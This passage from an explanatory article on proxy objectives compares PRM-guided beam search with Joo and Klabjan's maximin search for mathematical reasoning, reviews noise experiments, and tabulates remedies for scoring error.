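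Marklund and colleagues also prove that, when capability is unlimited, a useful proxy may need to carry a great deal of information about the true objective. Suppose that the user needs an expected value of at least 0.5, that maximising an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, and that even a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome with an average probability of at most one in a million. By their formula, the proxy must then carry at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true objective. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but still treats the groups as independent. Films with similar recipes usually have related lifetimes, so the bound may greatly overstate the information that Ada's user needs.

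### When a score misleads the search partway

Some searches build an answer in steps, using a score to choose which partial answers to continue. In mathematical reasoning, for example, a language model writes several partial solutions, a process reward model scores them, and beam search extends the highest-scoring ones. A few scoring errors can make the search discard every partial solution that would have led to the right answer. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this at each step, only 36 per cent of searches will still have such a partial solution after 20 steps.

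Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, change the rule for what to keep. Their "maximin" search chooses the set $S$ of partial solutions that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of solution $i$ and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two solutions, from 0 to 1. They assume that similar solutions have similar scoring errors. If $B$ correctly limits the size and roughness of these errors, the penalty is exactly the largest total error that the chosen set could have.

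Suppose the search can keep two of three partial solutions, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each. Beam search keeps the near-copies, so one shared error can ruin both. With $B=0.5$, maximin search assigns 0.79 to the near-copies and 0.96 to the pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.80, so it keeps the more varied pair.

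If the search keeps only one solution, the penalty is $B$ for every candidate, so the highest score still wins. The rule could therefore help a black-box optimiser choose a varied batch of designs to test, but it can't help choose the final one. It also offers little protection if all the candidates share the same error.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two language models, four sets of mathematics problems and two search budgets. Maximin search was best or joint best in 14 of the 16 combinations. On the two larger problem sets, its accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points below that of beam search to 4.4 points above it.

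They also added independent normal noise to the scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1.0, accuracy fell by 12.7 per cent of its noise-free level for beam search and 1.4 per cent for maximin search. At 3.0, it fell by 16.9 and 5.4 per cent. These percentages fit noise-free totals of 71 and 74 solved problems, although the paper also gives 76 and 79. On the lower totals, beam search solved nine fewer problems with noise of 1.0, and maximin search solved one fewer.

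The difference is clear, but the experiment doesn't test the protection that the theorem describes, because the penalty guards against errors that similar solutions share and the added errors were independent. Any rule that relies less on the scores will lose less when noise corrupts them, and a rule that ignored them would lose nothing. The main benchmark is better evidence about systematic error because it used the reward model's own mistakes.

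### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Error it suits | What the user must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings | Fresh noise | The errors average out |
| Robust regression | Occasional gross errors, fresh or frozen separately for each design | Fewer than 24 per cent of readings are badly wrong |
| Max-min over correlated proxies | Systematic error, or a frozen perturbation | The correlation under a reference policy |
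| Regret optimisation | Systematic error, or a frozen perturbation | How large the errors can be |
| Early stopping | Systematic error that does harm only under strong pressure | The largest possible angle between proxy and goal |
| Maximin guided search | Systematic error shared by similar candidates | Which candidates are similar, and how large the errors can be |
| Re-scoring the best designs | Systematic error, or a frozen perturbation | The true value of some designs |

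Most remedies for systematic error need a number that the user can get only by measuring the true objective. Suppose Ada's user runs lifetime tests on 30 ordinary films and finds a correlation of 0.7 between lifetime and score. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85. Over that range, the max-min guarantee for picking at random from the top 30 of 100 films runs from −0.37 to +0.46, so the user can't tell whether the guaranteed result is better than an average film. If the user instead tests the 30 highest-scoring films, the results will show directly which lasts longest.
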